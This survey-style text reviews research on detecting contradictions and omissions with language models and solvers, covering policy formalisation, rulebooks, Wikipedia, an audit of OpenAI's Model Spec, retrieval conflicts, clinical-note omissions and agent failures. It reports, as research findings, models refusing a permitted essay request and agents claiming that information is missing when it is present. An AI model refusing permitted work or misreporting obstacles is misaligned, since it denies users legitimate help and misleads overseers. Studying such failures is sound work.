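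### Too weak or too strong

A formula does not always need to match the text exactly. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out that the acceptable direction of error depends on how the formula is used. A company enforcing a security rule needs a formula at least as strong as the rule, because a weaker one would let violations through. A customer relying on the rule needs a formula no stronger than the rule, because a stronger one may lead the customer to assume protections that are absent.

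Their example is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One candidate formula requires both sides of the connection to present certificates and each request to carry a signed payment token. A weaker candidate requires only the certificates. The method works like this:

- A language model proposes several candidate formulas.
- A solver arranges them from stronger to weaker by testing which ones entail which others.
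- Starting from a formula that is strong enough, a language model considers a weaker one and judges only the extra cases it would allow. Here these are requests with certificates but no token.
- If those cases still satisfy the original rule, the search moves to the weaker formula. Otherwise it stops.

If the company must follow card-industry rules that require proof of authorisation for payments, the extra cases are unacceptable and the search keeps the stronger formula. A second search runs in the opposite direction to find what a customer can safely assume. If the two searches end at different formulas, the cases where the formulas differ remain unclear.

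In one test, experts judged the selected formulas safe to enforce for all 20 AWS security rules. Choosing the most common translation instead gave an unsafe formula in 25% of cases. Asking the same language model to judge each formula as a whole also gave an unsafe formula in 25% of cases, and the model rejected every candidate in another 30%, so breaking the decision into small comparisons seems to have helped. The guarantee still depends on the model never wrongly accepting the extra cases. An LLM judge flagged suspect selections among 152 further rules, and people confirmed that three were too weak. They did not inspect the rest, so there may be more.

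### Leaving some conditions in words

Many policies use terms that nobody can define precisely in logic, such as "hateful" or "an immediate threat". Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, leave these in English and formalise only the connections between them. In their system, Logitext, a content policy might become

disruptive = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅)

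where C₁ stands for "addressed at a group" and C₄ for a description of violence. A language model decides whether each description fits a message, and the solver Z3 works out the result.

The solver and the language model can also alternate. To create a test message that breaks the policy without mentioning violence, Z3 finds a suitable combination of true and false values for the conditions. The language model writes a message to fit, checks it against each condition and revises it if any check fails. If the message still doesn't fit after a set number of attempts, Z3 finds another combination. When no combinations are left, Logitext returns "unsatisfiable". This result is weaker than an ordinary solver's proof, because a suitable message may exist that the language model failed to write.

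In tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Logitext classified texts more accurately than a prompt with a few examples on seven of ten tasks. On one task about companies' supply-chain disclosures, Logitext's accuracy was 33%, compared with 72% for the prompt. Oh and colleagues attribute most failures to wrong judgements about individual conditions, which the formula combines strictly. A model reading the whole policy sometimes reached the right answer despite such mistakes. Some errors came from annotations in which a list of examples had become a list of requirements.

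### The cost of checking

A solver can check forty claims for a contradiction with a single query on the whole set, without examining each of the more than a trillion possible subsets. That query can still be hard. Even when every variable is either true or false, the problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on some inputs. For full first-order logic, which allows unrestricted use of "for all" and "there exists", no program can settle every case.

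Practical systems therefore restrict the logic or set time limits. VERIMED uses only linear arithmetic and true-or-false conditions, without "for all" statements. A solver can always reach an answer on such formulas, given enough time and memory. Clark and Katz stopped each solver check after three seconds by default. AWS advises customers to avoid exponents and split large policies, because its service can otherwise return "too complex" instead of a verdict.

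At the sizes tested so far, translation seems to be the slower step. Amrollahi and colleagues ran solver queries on single traffic and wildlife rules, and all of them finished in under a second. Amazon's service averages 5 to 15 seconds per answer, which An and colleagues attribute to the three language-model calls. They also converted a 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables, and the number of rules grew steadily with the number of pages. Solving time may not grow as steadily, because a few rules with complicated arithmetic can be harder to check than hundreds of simple ones.

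## Contradictions across document collections and rulebooks

When the two sides of a contradiction are in different documents, a checker has to find them before it can compare them. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the collection's size. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a system that looks for conflicting rules in the written policies of a US police department. The department's 84 or so policy documents divide into 19,737 passages, which make about 195 million pairs.

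### Finding the second passage

The usual shortcut is similarity search, which lets an LLM judge compare each passage only with its nearest neighbours in meaning.

Baker and colleagues tested this on 26 conflicts between real passages in the department's policies. When the judge received both passages, it recognised 73% of the conflicts. But the search placed the conflicting passage among the ten nearest neighbours only 57% of the time, so they estimate that the two steps together would catch about 42%. The search works well when the rules share wording, as when one sets a minimum of 20 hours and the other a minimum of 16. It failed to match a rule that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty with one that officers must wear uniform on extra-duty jobs. The rules conflict for a narcotics officer who takes an extra-duty job, but neither passage was among the other's 20 nearest neighbours.

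A second version of the system does not use similarity search. A cheap model compares every section of one document with a list of all the requirements in another, and a stronger model re-examines the possible matches. It caught 88.5% of the 26 test conflicts when it had only 16 requirements to choose from, and 61.5% when it had to search whole documents. Checking one document against the entire library this way would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80, whereas the similarity version scanned the whole library in five minutes for $13. The test conflicts came from another automated search, so the library may contain conflicts that none of these methods found.

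*CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, University of South Florida, 2026) changes the similarity search in two ways. A language model adds a sentence of context to each clause, because "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could concern leave, overtime or purchasing. The model also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one, and the search favours passages that resemble the imaginary clause. With the added context, the search retrieved 98% of conflicts, up from 74%.

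Baker and colleagues also tried searching with imaginary passages, but it did not help. The difference may come from the test material. Sami and colleagues wrote the conflicts in their two collections of staff policies themselves, each as a counterpart to an existing clause, so the two sides of each conflict probably had more in common than the police department's rules about uniforms did.

### Why nobody can confirm consistency

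Semnani and colleagues, whose study of Wikipedia supplied several earlier examples, define the task formally. Let C be a collection of documents and f a fact taken from one of them. Then:

- f is inconsistent with C if there is some set of documents E ⊆ C that contradicts f
- f is consistent with C if no set of documents E ⊆ C contradicts f.

E is a set because a contradiction may depend on more than one document. One Wikipedia article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. According to a second, the sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that impression to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. The second and third articles contradict the first only when combined.

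No checker could read every combination of documents, because even 100 documents have more than 10³⁰ subsets. A logic solver could avoid listing the subsets, but only if someone had translated the whole collection into formulas. In practice, a checker reads just what its search returns, so "consistent" means only that it found no conflict there. Annotators for Semnani and colleagues read an average of 21 passages before accepting a fact as consistent.

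### A search through Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues, who are at Stanford University, built a program called CLAIRE that alternates between searching and checking. It starts with a fact and the paragraph that contains it. At each step, a language model reviews what it has found so far and chooses what to do next:

- search Wikipedia with a new question
- clarify a name, by retrieving passages about people, places or events with similar names and writing a summary of how they differ
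- explain a term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis
- report an inconsistency.

After up to ten steps, the model gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1.

Names need clarifying because different people can share one. For example, one article gives Jonathan Browning's birth year as 1859, while another gives the gunsmith Jonathan Browning's as 1805. The man born in 1859 was the gunsmith's son, so the articles don't contradict each other. All the systems that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people or things with the same name.

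Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia to estimate how common inconsistencies are. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample. The researchers conclude that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with another. They call this a lower bound because nobody checked the other 656 facts for conflicts that CLAIRE had missed. But the sample is small, and the 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, so 1.6% is a safer minimum, which would still amount to tens of millions of facts.

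The same method found conflicts in datasets for testing fact-checkers. In one, FEVEROUS, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported by Wikipedia also had evidence against them elsewhere in Wikipedia. A fact-checker that found the opposing passage would lose marks for a reasonable answer.

Semnani and colleagues then assembled a test set called WikiCollide, with 331 inconsistent facts and 624 that people had accepted as consistent. Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, CLAIRE reached an AUROC of 75.1% on the test half. A simpler system that searched once and made a single judgement reached 73.0%, so the repeated searching added little. Both systems would probably do better on ordinary facts, because a simple detector had already wrongly flagged every consistent fact in WikiCollide. Semnani and colleagues had discarded the facts that this detector passed as consistent, to save annotators' time.

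CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with a browser extension based on CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension. One editor said that finding articles with overlapping information was among the harder parts of the work without it. The trial was small, and Semnani and colleagues had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. An ordinary article would have fewer inconsistencies to find, but the editor would still have to deal with the same number of false alarms.

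### Conflicts that disappear in context

The editors' main complaints included false alarms. One wrote of feeling "very annoyed every time it was wrong". In the article on Palladian architecture, the extension flagged American buildings because the buildings' own articles described them as Georgian or Renaissance Revival. It treated the styles as mutually exclusive. Whether the articles conflict depends on how one defines the styles, and these definitions overlap.

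Differences in notation can also lead a checker to report a false contradiction. One article gives the formula of the mineral chrysoberyl as Al₂BeO₄ and another as BeAl₂O₄, but both formulas list the same atoms in a different order. A checker can also mistake two people's beliefs for two claims about the world. For example, "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" can both be true.

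In rulebooks, the missing context is often an exception or a limit on who must follow the rule. For this reason, As Sami and colleagues count two clauses as contradictory only if both apply to some situation and no course of action satisfies both. A university can set different leave rules for professors and temporary staff without contradicting itself, because no employee falls under both. A general rule may also seem to conflict with a clause in another document until one reads the exception in the sentence after the rule.

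Their system, CLASH, shows the LLM judge five clauses on either side of each suspect clause. In one comparison, this cut false alarms from 29 to 5. They also ran it on unaltered documents and, checking the results by hand, confirmed three contradictions in the university's own regulations and two in the US Department of Defense's policies for civilian staff.

### Auditing OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public rulebook for how the company's language models should behave. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, audited the August 2026 version with a method called VeriSpec. They kept the rules in English because translating them into logic could lose the differences between words such as "may", "should" and "must".

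The audit has three stages:

1. Extract the rules. A language model records the condition under which each rule applies (P) and the behaviour it requires (Q). It also attaches relevant context from elsewhere in the document, such as examples and exceptions. This produced 405 rules.
2. Group the rules. The Model Spec assigns its sections to five levels of authority, and a rule at a higher level overrides one at a lower level. Only rules at the same level can therefore conflict without the document settling the matter. The 405 rules make 81,810 pairs, so VeriSpec sorts them by topic and level and merges small groups with related ones. The result was 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.
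3. Look for conflicts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reads each group with its context, five times in all. To report a conflict, it must describe a witness, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and explain why the context does not resolve the problem.

In symbols, two rules at the same level are inconsistent if there is a possible situation s such that

P₁(s) and P₂(s) both hold, but no response satisfies both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s), given the context.

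The airline refund rules in the previous section needed the same kind of test because they conflicted only when both rules' conditions held at once. Here a language model judges instead of a solver, so a reported conflict is an argument for a person to check, not a proof.

One confirmed conflict concerns computer code:

- Rule 1. P₁: the user asks the model to transform a text. Q₁: the model changes nothing that the user did not ask it to change.
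- Rule 2. P₂: the model produces code that somebody will run. Q₂: the code should typically run without syntax errors.

For the witness, suppose a user submits a program with a missing bracket, asks the model to add explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. Both conditions hold. If the model leaves the bracket out, the code will not run, which breaks rule 2. If it adds the bracket, it makes a change the user did not request, which breaks rule 1. It cannot leave the bracket out and mention the problem separately, because the user wants only code. The word "typically" allows exceptions to rule 2, but the document does not say whether this is one.

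VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Xie and colleagues compared it with simpler methods that used the same model and also ran five times:

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the whole document | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| One prompt contains the whole document | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Original text, one section at a time, witness required | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
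| Extracted rules, grouped by section, witness required | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, plain detection with no witness required | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

When the model read the whole document, it often reported a conflict because it had overlooked a nearby exception. For example, it reported that permission to transform a user's text conflicted with limits on content, although the same passage extends that permission to otherwise restricted content. Checking one section at a time missed the conflict over code because the two rules are in different sections. Plain detection compared the right rules, but the context resolved most of the 221 conflicts it reported. Too few conflicts were confirmed to rank the methods precisely, but a reviewer would clearly prefer to check 13 reports rather than 221.

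The other four confirmed conflicts vary in strength. One is between obeying local law and telling users when the model has left something out for legal reasons, since a law could forbid the model to reveal the omission. Another arises when a developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". The model is supposed to return the translation without comment, but also to point out false premises. In the third, a user wants a fictional speech in favour of slavery. One rule requires the model to state clearly that such violations of human rights are wrong, while another forbids it to impose an objective viewpoint on creative work.

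The weakest case involves a parent who has put a child at risk and asks for reassurance. One rule permits polite reassurance and the other forbids flattery. But a model that withholds reassurance breaks neither rule, so the pair does not seem to meet Xie and colleagues' definition. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions. The number of conflicts VeriSpec missed is unknown.

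### Inferring defects from how models behave

An earlier method looks for defects in the same document by comparing how models respond to hard cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) reasoned that models trained on unclear or conflicting rules would resolve such cases differently from one another. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

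Twelve models from four companies answered each request. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each of two values, from 0 to 6. The disagreement score is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the models. If five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1 on one value, the standard deviation is about 2.3, well above the 1.5 that Zhang and colleagues count as high.

Three LLM judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. The majority of judges found fault with all five answers for 9.7% of the requests on which the models disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% of those on which they largely agreed. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found real tensions, such as between assuming users have good intentions and refusing to give risky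 information. But they do not report what share of the flagged cases were defects in the document, so the method's precision cannot be compared with VeriSpec's 5 out of 13.

Xie and colleagues object that disagreement is indirect evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the Model Spec each model learned from, and models can also differ because of their abilities or other training. Disagreement also can't reveal a conflict that all the models resolve in the same way. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples supports this. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so their disagreement was low. The judges still marked the refusals as violations, because the Model Spec requires models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a tension between that rule and the rules on factual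 accuracy, but the models may have failed to follow a clear rule.

Testing behaviour can reveal vague rules as well as contradictory ones, whereas VeriSpec looks only for pairs of rules that no response can satisfy. For example, when users asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges accepted all the answers, which suggests that the document gives too little guidance on what a good refusal contains. Disagreements between the judges can also be informative. When a parent asked for a home-schooling curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, OpenAI's o3 found no false statements in the resulting curriculum, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omissions a failure of accuracy. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, so some of the apparent violations depend on which model is judging.

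The two methods could be combined by using requests on which models disagree to locate possible conflicts, then auditing the text to establish whether two rules conflict.

### Conflicts among retrieved passages

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search for relevant passages before answering a question. The passages may disagree, and any check for contradictions has to be quick because a user is waiting. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, point out that 20 retrieved documents make 190 pairs, too many to check separately for every question. They therefore gave models the whole set at once and asked whether it contained a conflict.

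Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was the best of the four models, with a precision of 95.1% but a recall of 56.6%. It caught 83% of the conflicts between two documents but about 45% of those within a single document. A language model had written the conflicts.

Gokul and colleagues also tested conflicts that appear only when three documents are read together. In their example, the Smiths always take winter holidays in the tropics, they ski every winter, and they take only one holiday a year. But these statements are compatible if the family lives near a ski slope. Human annotators recognised only 17 of 40 such conflicts, which suggests that some of the models' misses were reasonable.

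A system can also look for conflicts when a document enters the collection, before anyone asks a question. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this with the LLM judge described earlier, which runs on GPT-4o mini, another 2024 model. A search gives the judge only the stored passages that resemble the new one, and when the judge flags a conflict, a person decides which version to keep. The judge recognised 67.4% of 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. Some of the pairs were too dissimilar for the search to find, so the whole system would have caught 59.5%.

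In a second test, the system received documents with altered names and other details. Without the check, the answer-writing model received an altered passage for 85% of the affected questions. With the check and a simulated reviewer who always chose correctly, this fell to 18%. The benefit for users was smaller. The share of answers that repeated an altered detail fell from 3.5% to 0.5%, and overall accuracy improved too little to be statistically reliable. Many of the altered details were implausible, so the model usually ignored them anyway.

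The system can also compare the retrieved passages when it answers a question and attach a warning if they conflict. It attached a warning to 81% of the affected questions for which it had retrieved both versions of the fact, but also to 14.5% of questions for which the retrieved passages did not conflict.

Real search results often seem to conflict only because the excerpts are short. In an example from *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Google's excerpts for the question "When did Toyota first come?" gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, these dates referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. The study therefore gave models longer extracts and asked them to classify the relation between the sources. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the correct category from five options for 65.3% of questions.

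The category of conflict determines how an assistant should answer. It should prefer the latest figure when some sources are out of date, but present both sides when experts disagree. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode handled the sources appropriately for 68.3% of questions. This rose to 76.6% when it first had to classify the conflict itself, and to 89.3% when the researchers supplied the correct category. Classifying first helped most on questions where opinions or research findings conflicted, raising the rate from 36.2% to 73.3%. For these questions, the model had often presented one side as the answer when given the ordinary prompt.

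## Missing information

Retrieved passages can agree with each other and still lack what a question requires. Missing information leaves no text to flag, and the standard for judging it depends on where the information went missing. There are four common cases:

| Case | Example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| An output omits something that its source contained | Ana's itinerary leaves out a rail strike mentioned in her emails | the facts in the source that the output should keep |
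| An input lacks a fact that the task needs | the airline's form requires a passport number and Ana's file has none | whether the input determines one correct answer or action |
| An agent acts before looking up what it could have found | the assistant books a hotel without opening the email that gives the conference venue | what the agent's tools would have returned before it acted |
| A model lacks the knowledge | without web access, the assistant gives the wrong opening year for a museum | whether the model answers the question correctly |

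The remedies also differ. The assistant can use the emails to add the strike back to the itinerary, but it has to ask Ana for her passport number.

### Finding deleted lines

The simplest omission is a line deleted from an otherwise identical copy. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning had the highest average F1, at 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code, where no model exceeded 40%.

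Three of the models also looked for inserted lines, which came from *Harry Potter*. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, far above their scores for deletions. Fu and colleagues then put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, which recovered much of the loss:

| Model | Poems, no marker | Poems, marker | Code, no marker | Code, marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
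| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 87.4% | 35.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2% | 50.4% | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 60.7% | 29.0% | 46.8% |

Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text. For each word it processes, the model calculates a "query", compares it with a "key" for every earlier word, and takes most of its information from the words whose keys match best. An inserted line has keys that a query can match, but a deleted line has none in the edited copy, so the model would have to detect that a line in the original has no match there.

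The evidence for this explanation is indirect. A marker shows where the deletions are and how many were made, which would help any reader, whatever mechanism they used. The comparison with insertions also exaggerates the difference, because a line of *Harry Potter* looks out of place in a poem even to someone who hasn't seen the original.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists Gemini 2.5 Flash first, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The task doesn't need a language model, since an ordinary program can compare two files line by line. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page that collects benchmark results, has a May 2026 entry for a pipeline that apparently turns the task into code. Using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pipeline scored 98.6% on poems and 100%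 on numbers, but only 44.7% on code changes.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Comparing lines does not work when the output rewords its source, as it usually does when an AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a spoken medical consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can detect these omissions. Fox, the lead author, is a physician at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and the team recommends a method it designed. The team released its prompts and test data.

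The researchers first needed notes that they knew to be complete. Two public collections pair transcripts of simulated consultations with notes written by clinicians, and other studies commonly treat these notes as the correct answer. A language model compared 98 of the notes with their transcripts and found material discrepancies in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Most of the discrepancies were facts missing from the notes. Some notes also recorded a doctor's guess, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", as a firm diagnosis.

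The auditing model was strict, and the notes in one collection are short by design. A good note can also leave out much of what was said. But the finding is a problem for studies that score AI notes against these references, because an AI note could lose marks for including a fact the clinician left out.

Fox and colleagues therefore built their own test from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript, other model calls checked the list, and the clinician's note was corrected to match it. The researchers then made copies of the corrected notes and planted one error in each copy, which produced 500 pairs of correct and flawed notes. The flawed note was missing a fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in the other 202.

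The main measure is the probability that a judge scores a flawed note below the sound version of the same note, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judges, all based on one GPT model, differed in whether they checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10, and whether they ran once or eight times. On this measure, they achieved 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

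In practice, a note arrives without a sound twin, and the judge has to decide whether to flag it:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the judges that gave a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best of the judges that answered yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List of facts, each checked separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

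### Why the usual remedies failed

Asking the judges to check completeness mostly made them flag more notes, both complete and incomplete. Running a judge eight times instead of once improved discrimination by only about 0.04 on average. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% in a separate judge from the company's own products. That judge flagged 12.1% of complete notes with or without the instruction, a rate Fox and colleagues consider too high.

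They also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. For the best of the eight judges, the highest-scoring prompt from GEPA improved discrimination on new consultations by 0.004, much less than the random variation between runs.

An earlier GEPA run had produced a more useful prompt, which told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This prompt failed at first because the judge had to answer without reasoning. When Fox and colleagues let the judge reason, it detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Prompt optimisation therefore failed for judges that could not reason, and a new search with reasoning switched on might do better.

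Models also catch wrong answers more often than missing ones in other subjects. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys based on the dictionary database WordNet, some with two wrong answers added and others with two right answers removed. Three Qwen2.5 models from 2024 caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers. The two smaller models restored 10% and 15% of the missing answers. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five additions per key when nothing was missing.

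Unlike models, people may be no worse at catching omissions than other errors. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of planted omissions and about the same share of other errors.

### Listing the facts first

An open question such as "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to look for. "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" does. The researchers' own method turns the first kind of question into many of the second:

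1. A model extracts the clinically important facts from the transcript, without seeing the note. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. A second stage removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. The program flags the note if any fact graded "critical" is absent.

The last step works better than calculating the share of facts that the note contains. On average, the checker found 95.3% of the facts in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes that share. In one subset of the data, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the share detected 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6%.

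The list alone provides only part of the benefit. Discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when a judge received the list but still gave one score for the whole note, and to 0.79 when the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact. Letting an ordinary judge reason without a list raised discrimination to 0.67.

The fact-by-fact method costs $0.45 per note and identifies the missing fact. The single prompt costs about a tenth as much and finds more omissions, but it returns only a score. If 10 of 100 notes had an omission, the fact-by-fact method would flag about five notes, half of them correctly, and the single prompt would flag about nine, roughly four of them correctly, so both would miss most omissions.

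Fox and colleagues recommend running a separate check for invented content alongside the fact-by-fact method, because an invented statement doesn't remove any facts from the list. The fact-by-fact method's discrimination was only 0.66 on added or altered content.

The fact-by-fact method resembles the way the researchers built the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. The researchers respond that a simpler method with different prompts, which also checks facts one by one, discriminated about as well. Fox also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the fact-by-fact method every time. This is useful evidence, but an independent clinician's review would be stronger.

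Results also depend on the model. A Gemini judge with an ordinary completeness prompt flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones, a better result than any GPT judge of that type achieved. It was still much better at detecting added and altered content than omissions, so this imbalance seems more general than the near-total failure on single notes.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

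Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they located in the complete clinical notes appeared in more than one place. A finding might be in both the examination section and the doctor's reasoning, so deleting it from the examination section would still leave it in the reasoning.

Both methods fail on notes in which a full restatement of the fact survived. Of 57 such notes, the single prompt flagged four. The fact-by-fact method flagged none, because it checks whether the note contains the fact, and these notes do.

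This counts as an omission if the examination section has to record every examination finding, but not if the note only has to preserve the fact somewhere. A clinician who reads only the examination section will miss the finding. In 55 of 61 such pairs, the surviving mention was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section against the facts that belong there, but they have not tested this.

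Neither method's threshold worked on real notes from commercial scribes. On 261 such notes, the fact-by-fact method flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had confirmed no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions the review missed. With a stricter threshold chosen on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those with no confirmed errors.

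### Facts missing from the input

An output can include everything in its source and still fail to answer the question. Suppose Ana asks when conference registration opens, and a search returns two pages about registration. The pages are relevant but insufficient, because they give the fee and the venue but not the opening time.

In a simple test, an LLM judge receives the question and the retrieved pages and decides whether the pages determine an answer. The judge doesn't need the correct answer, so the test can run before the assistant replies. However, if the pages omit when registration opens, the judge might use last year's time from its training data and call the pages sufficient. In a stricter version, the judge must describe two situations that both fit the pages but lead to different answers, such as registration opening at eight and registration opening at nine. For a written policy,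 a logic solver's "satisfiable" verdict supplies a similar pair.

A judge can also report too much missing information, as the tax models did in most of the cases that were complete. It should therefore treat information as missing only if that information could change the answer, not whenever a fuller description is possible.

A related test is whether a model abstains when the input is insufficient. AbstentionBench, a collection of such tests, includes a set of mathematical word problems called UMWP, some of which cannot be solved. An example of the type would be a question about Ana's change from a €50 note that does not give the price of what she bought. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* gives results from May 2026:

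| Model | Unsolvable problems on which it abstained | Abstentions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 62.3% | 100% |

These models never declined a solvable problem, but they answered about a third of the unsolvable ones. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 53 unsolvable problems, which would make GPT-5.2's lead three problems. Models in the tax study also often answered after researchers had removed a necessary number. Word problems are short and self-contained, so neither result shows how often a model would abstain when a long set of search results lacks one detail.

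### Acting before looking

An agent can often look up a missing fact itself. Suppose an assistant books Ana a hotel on the opposite side of Lisbon from her conference, and the venue was named in an email that the assistant could have read but didn't. To identify this kind of failure, an evaluator needs a record of what the agent did and what its tools could have returned.

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-5 mini. Thirty came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and 30 from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping. For each failure, the researchers asked whether the agent had the information it needed when it took the action that went wrong.

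| Cause of failure | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without obtaining the information | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| The agent had the information but overlooked it | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Other | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

In one AppWorld task, the agent had to delete a payment card from several apps, but it deleted the card from only one and assumed no other app stored it. The counts are shares of failures, not of all runs, and the samples are small. A text-matching program labelled the ALFWorld failures and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled those from AppWorld, so differences between the two columns may partly reflect the different labelling methods.

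The remedy, also called ACCORD, pauses the agent before any action that changes something, such as placing an order. A second agent reads the proposed action, searches the record for relevant facts, and uses read-only tools to look up anything still missing. It then approves the action or returns the conflicting evidence. ACCORD also adds instructions to explore first and to inspect content instead of guessing. On AppWorld's harder tasks, it raised the success rate of GPT-5 mini from 42.0% to 62.6% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 73.4% to 84.2%.

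Much of this gain came from the instructions. GPT-5 mini reached a 60.4% success rate on the harder tasks with two added prompts and no second agent. The second agent helped more on the ordinary tasks, raising the rate from 72.0% to 78.0%. Asking the agent to survey its surroundings at the start, without the other prompt, slightly reduced success on these tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent does not yet know which facts its later actions will need.

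Sometimes an agent reports that information is missing when it is not. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) describes AgentScope, a program that checks such reports. It searches the agent's record for phrases such as "cannot be determined", then uses a language model to check whether the information appears in earlier steps. AgentScope classifies the failure as "insufficient context" if the information is absent and as a "context miss" if it is present.

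This check covers only what has entered the record. Suppose the assistant reports that it has no venue for the conference, but has never searched Ana's email. AgentScope would confirm that the venue is absent, although one search would have found it. An agent that guesses without mentioning a gap may not trigger the check. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, AgentScope identified the correct type of failure in 42% to 46% of 303 runs with planted failures. That figure covers ten types of failure, including loops and faulty tool calls, so it does not measure how well this check works.

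### Knowledge the model lacks

Without a source to consult, a model has to answer from what it learned in training. Comparing repeated answers can reveal a lack of knowledge, but not when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Another approach is to look inside the model for signs that it lacks the knowledge.

*GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients, which show how each of a model's internal weights would have to change to bring its output closer to some target. In training, the target is the correct text. A detector does not have the correct answer, so GRADE uses a substitute. One version runs before the model answers and calculates how the weights would have to change to make the model more certain of its next word. The other runs after the model answers and calculates the change that would make that answer more probable.

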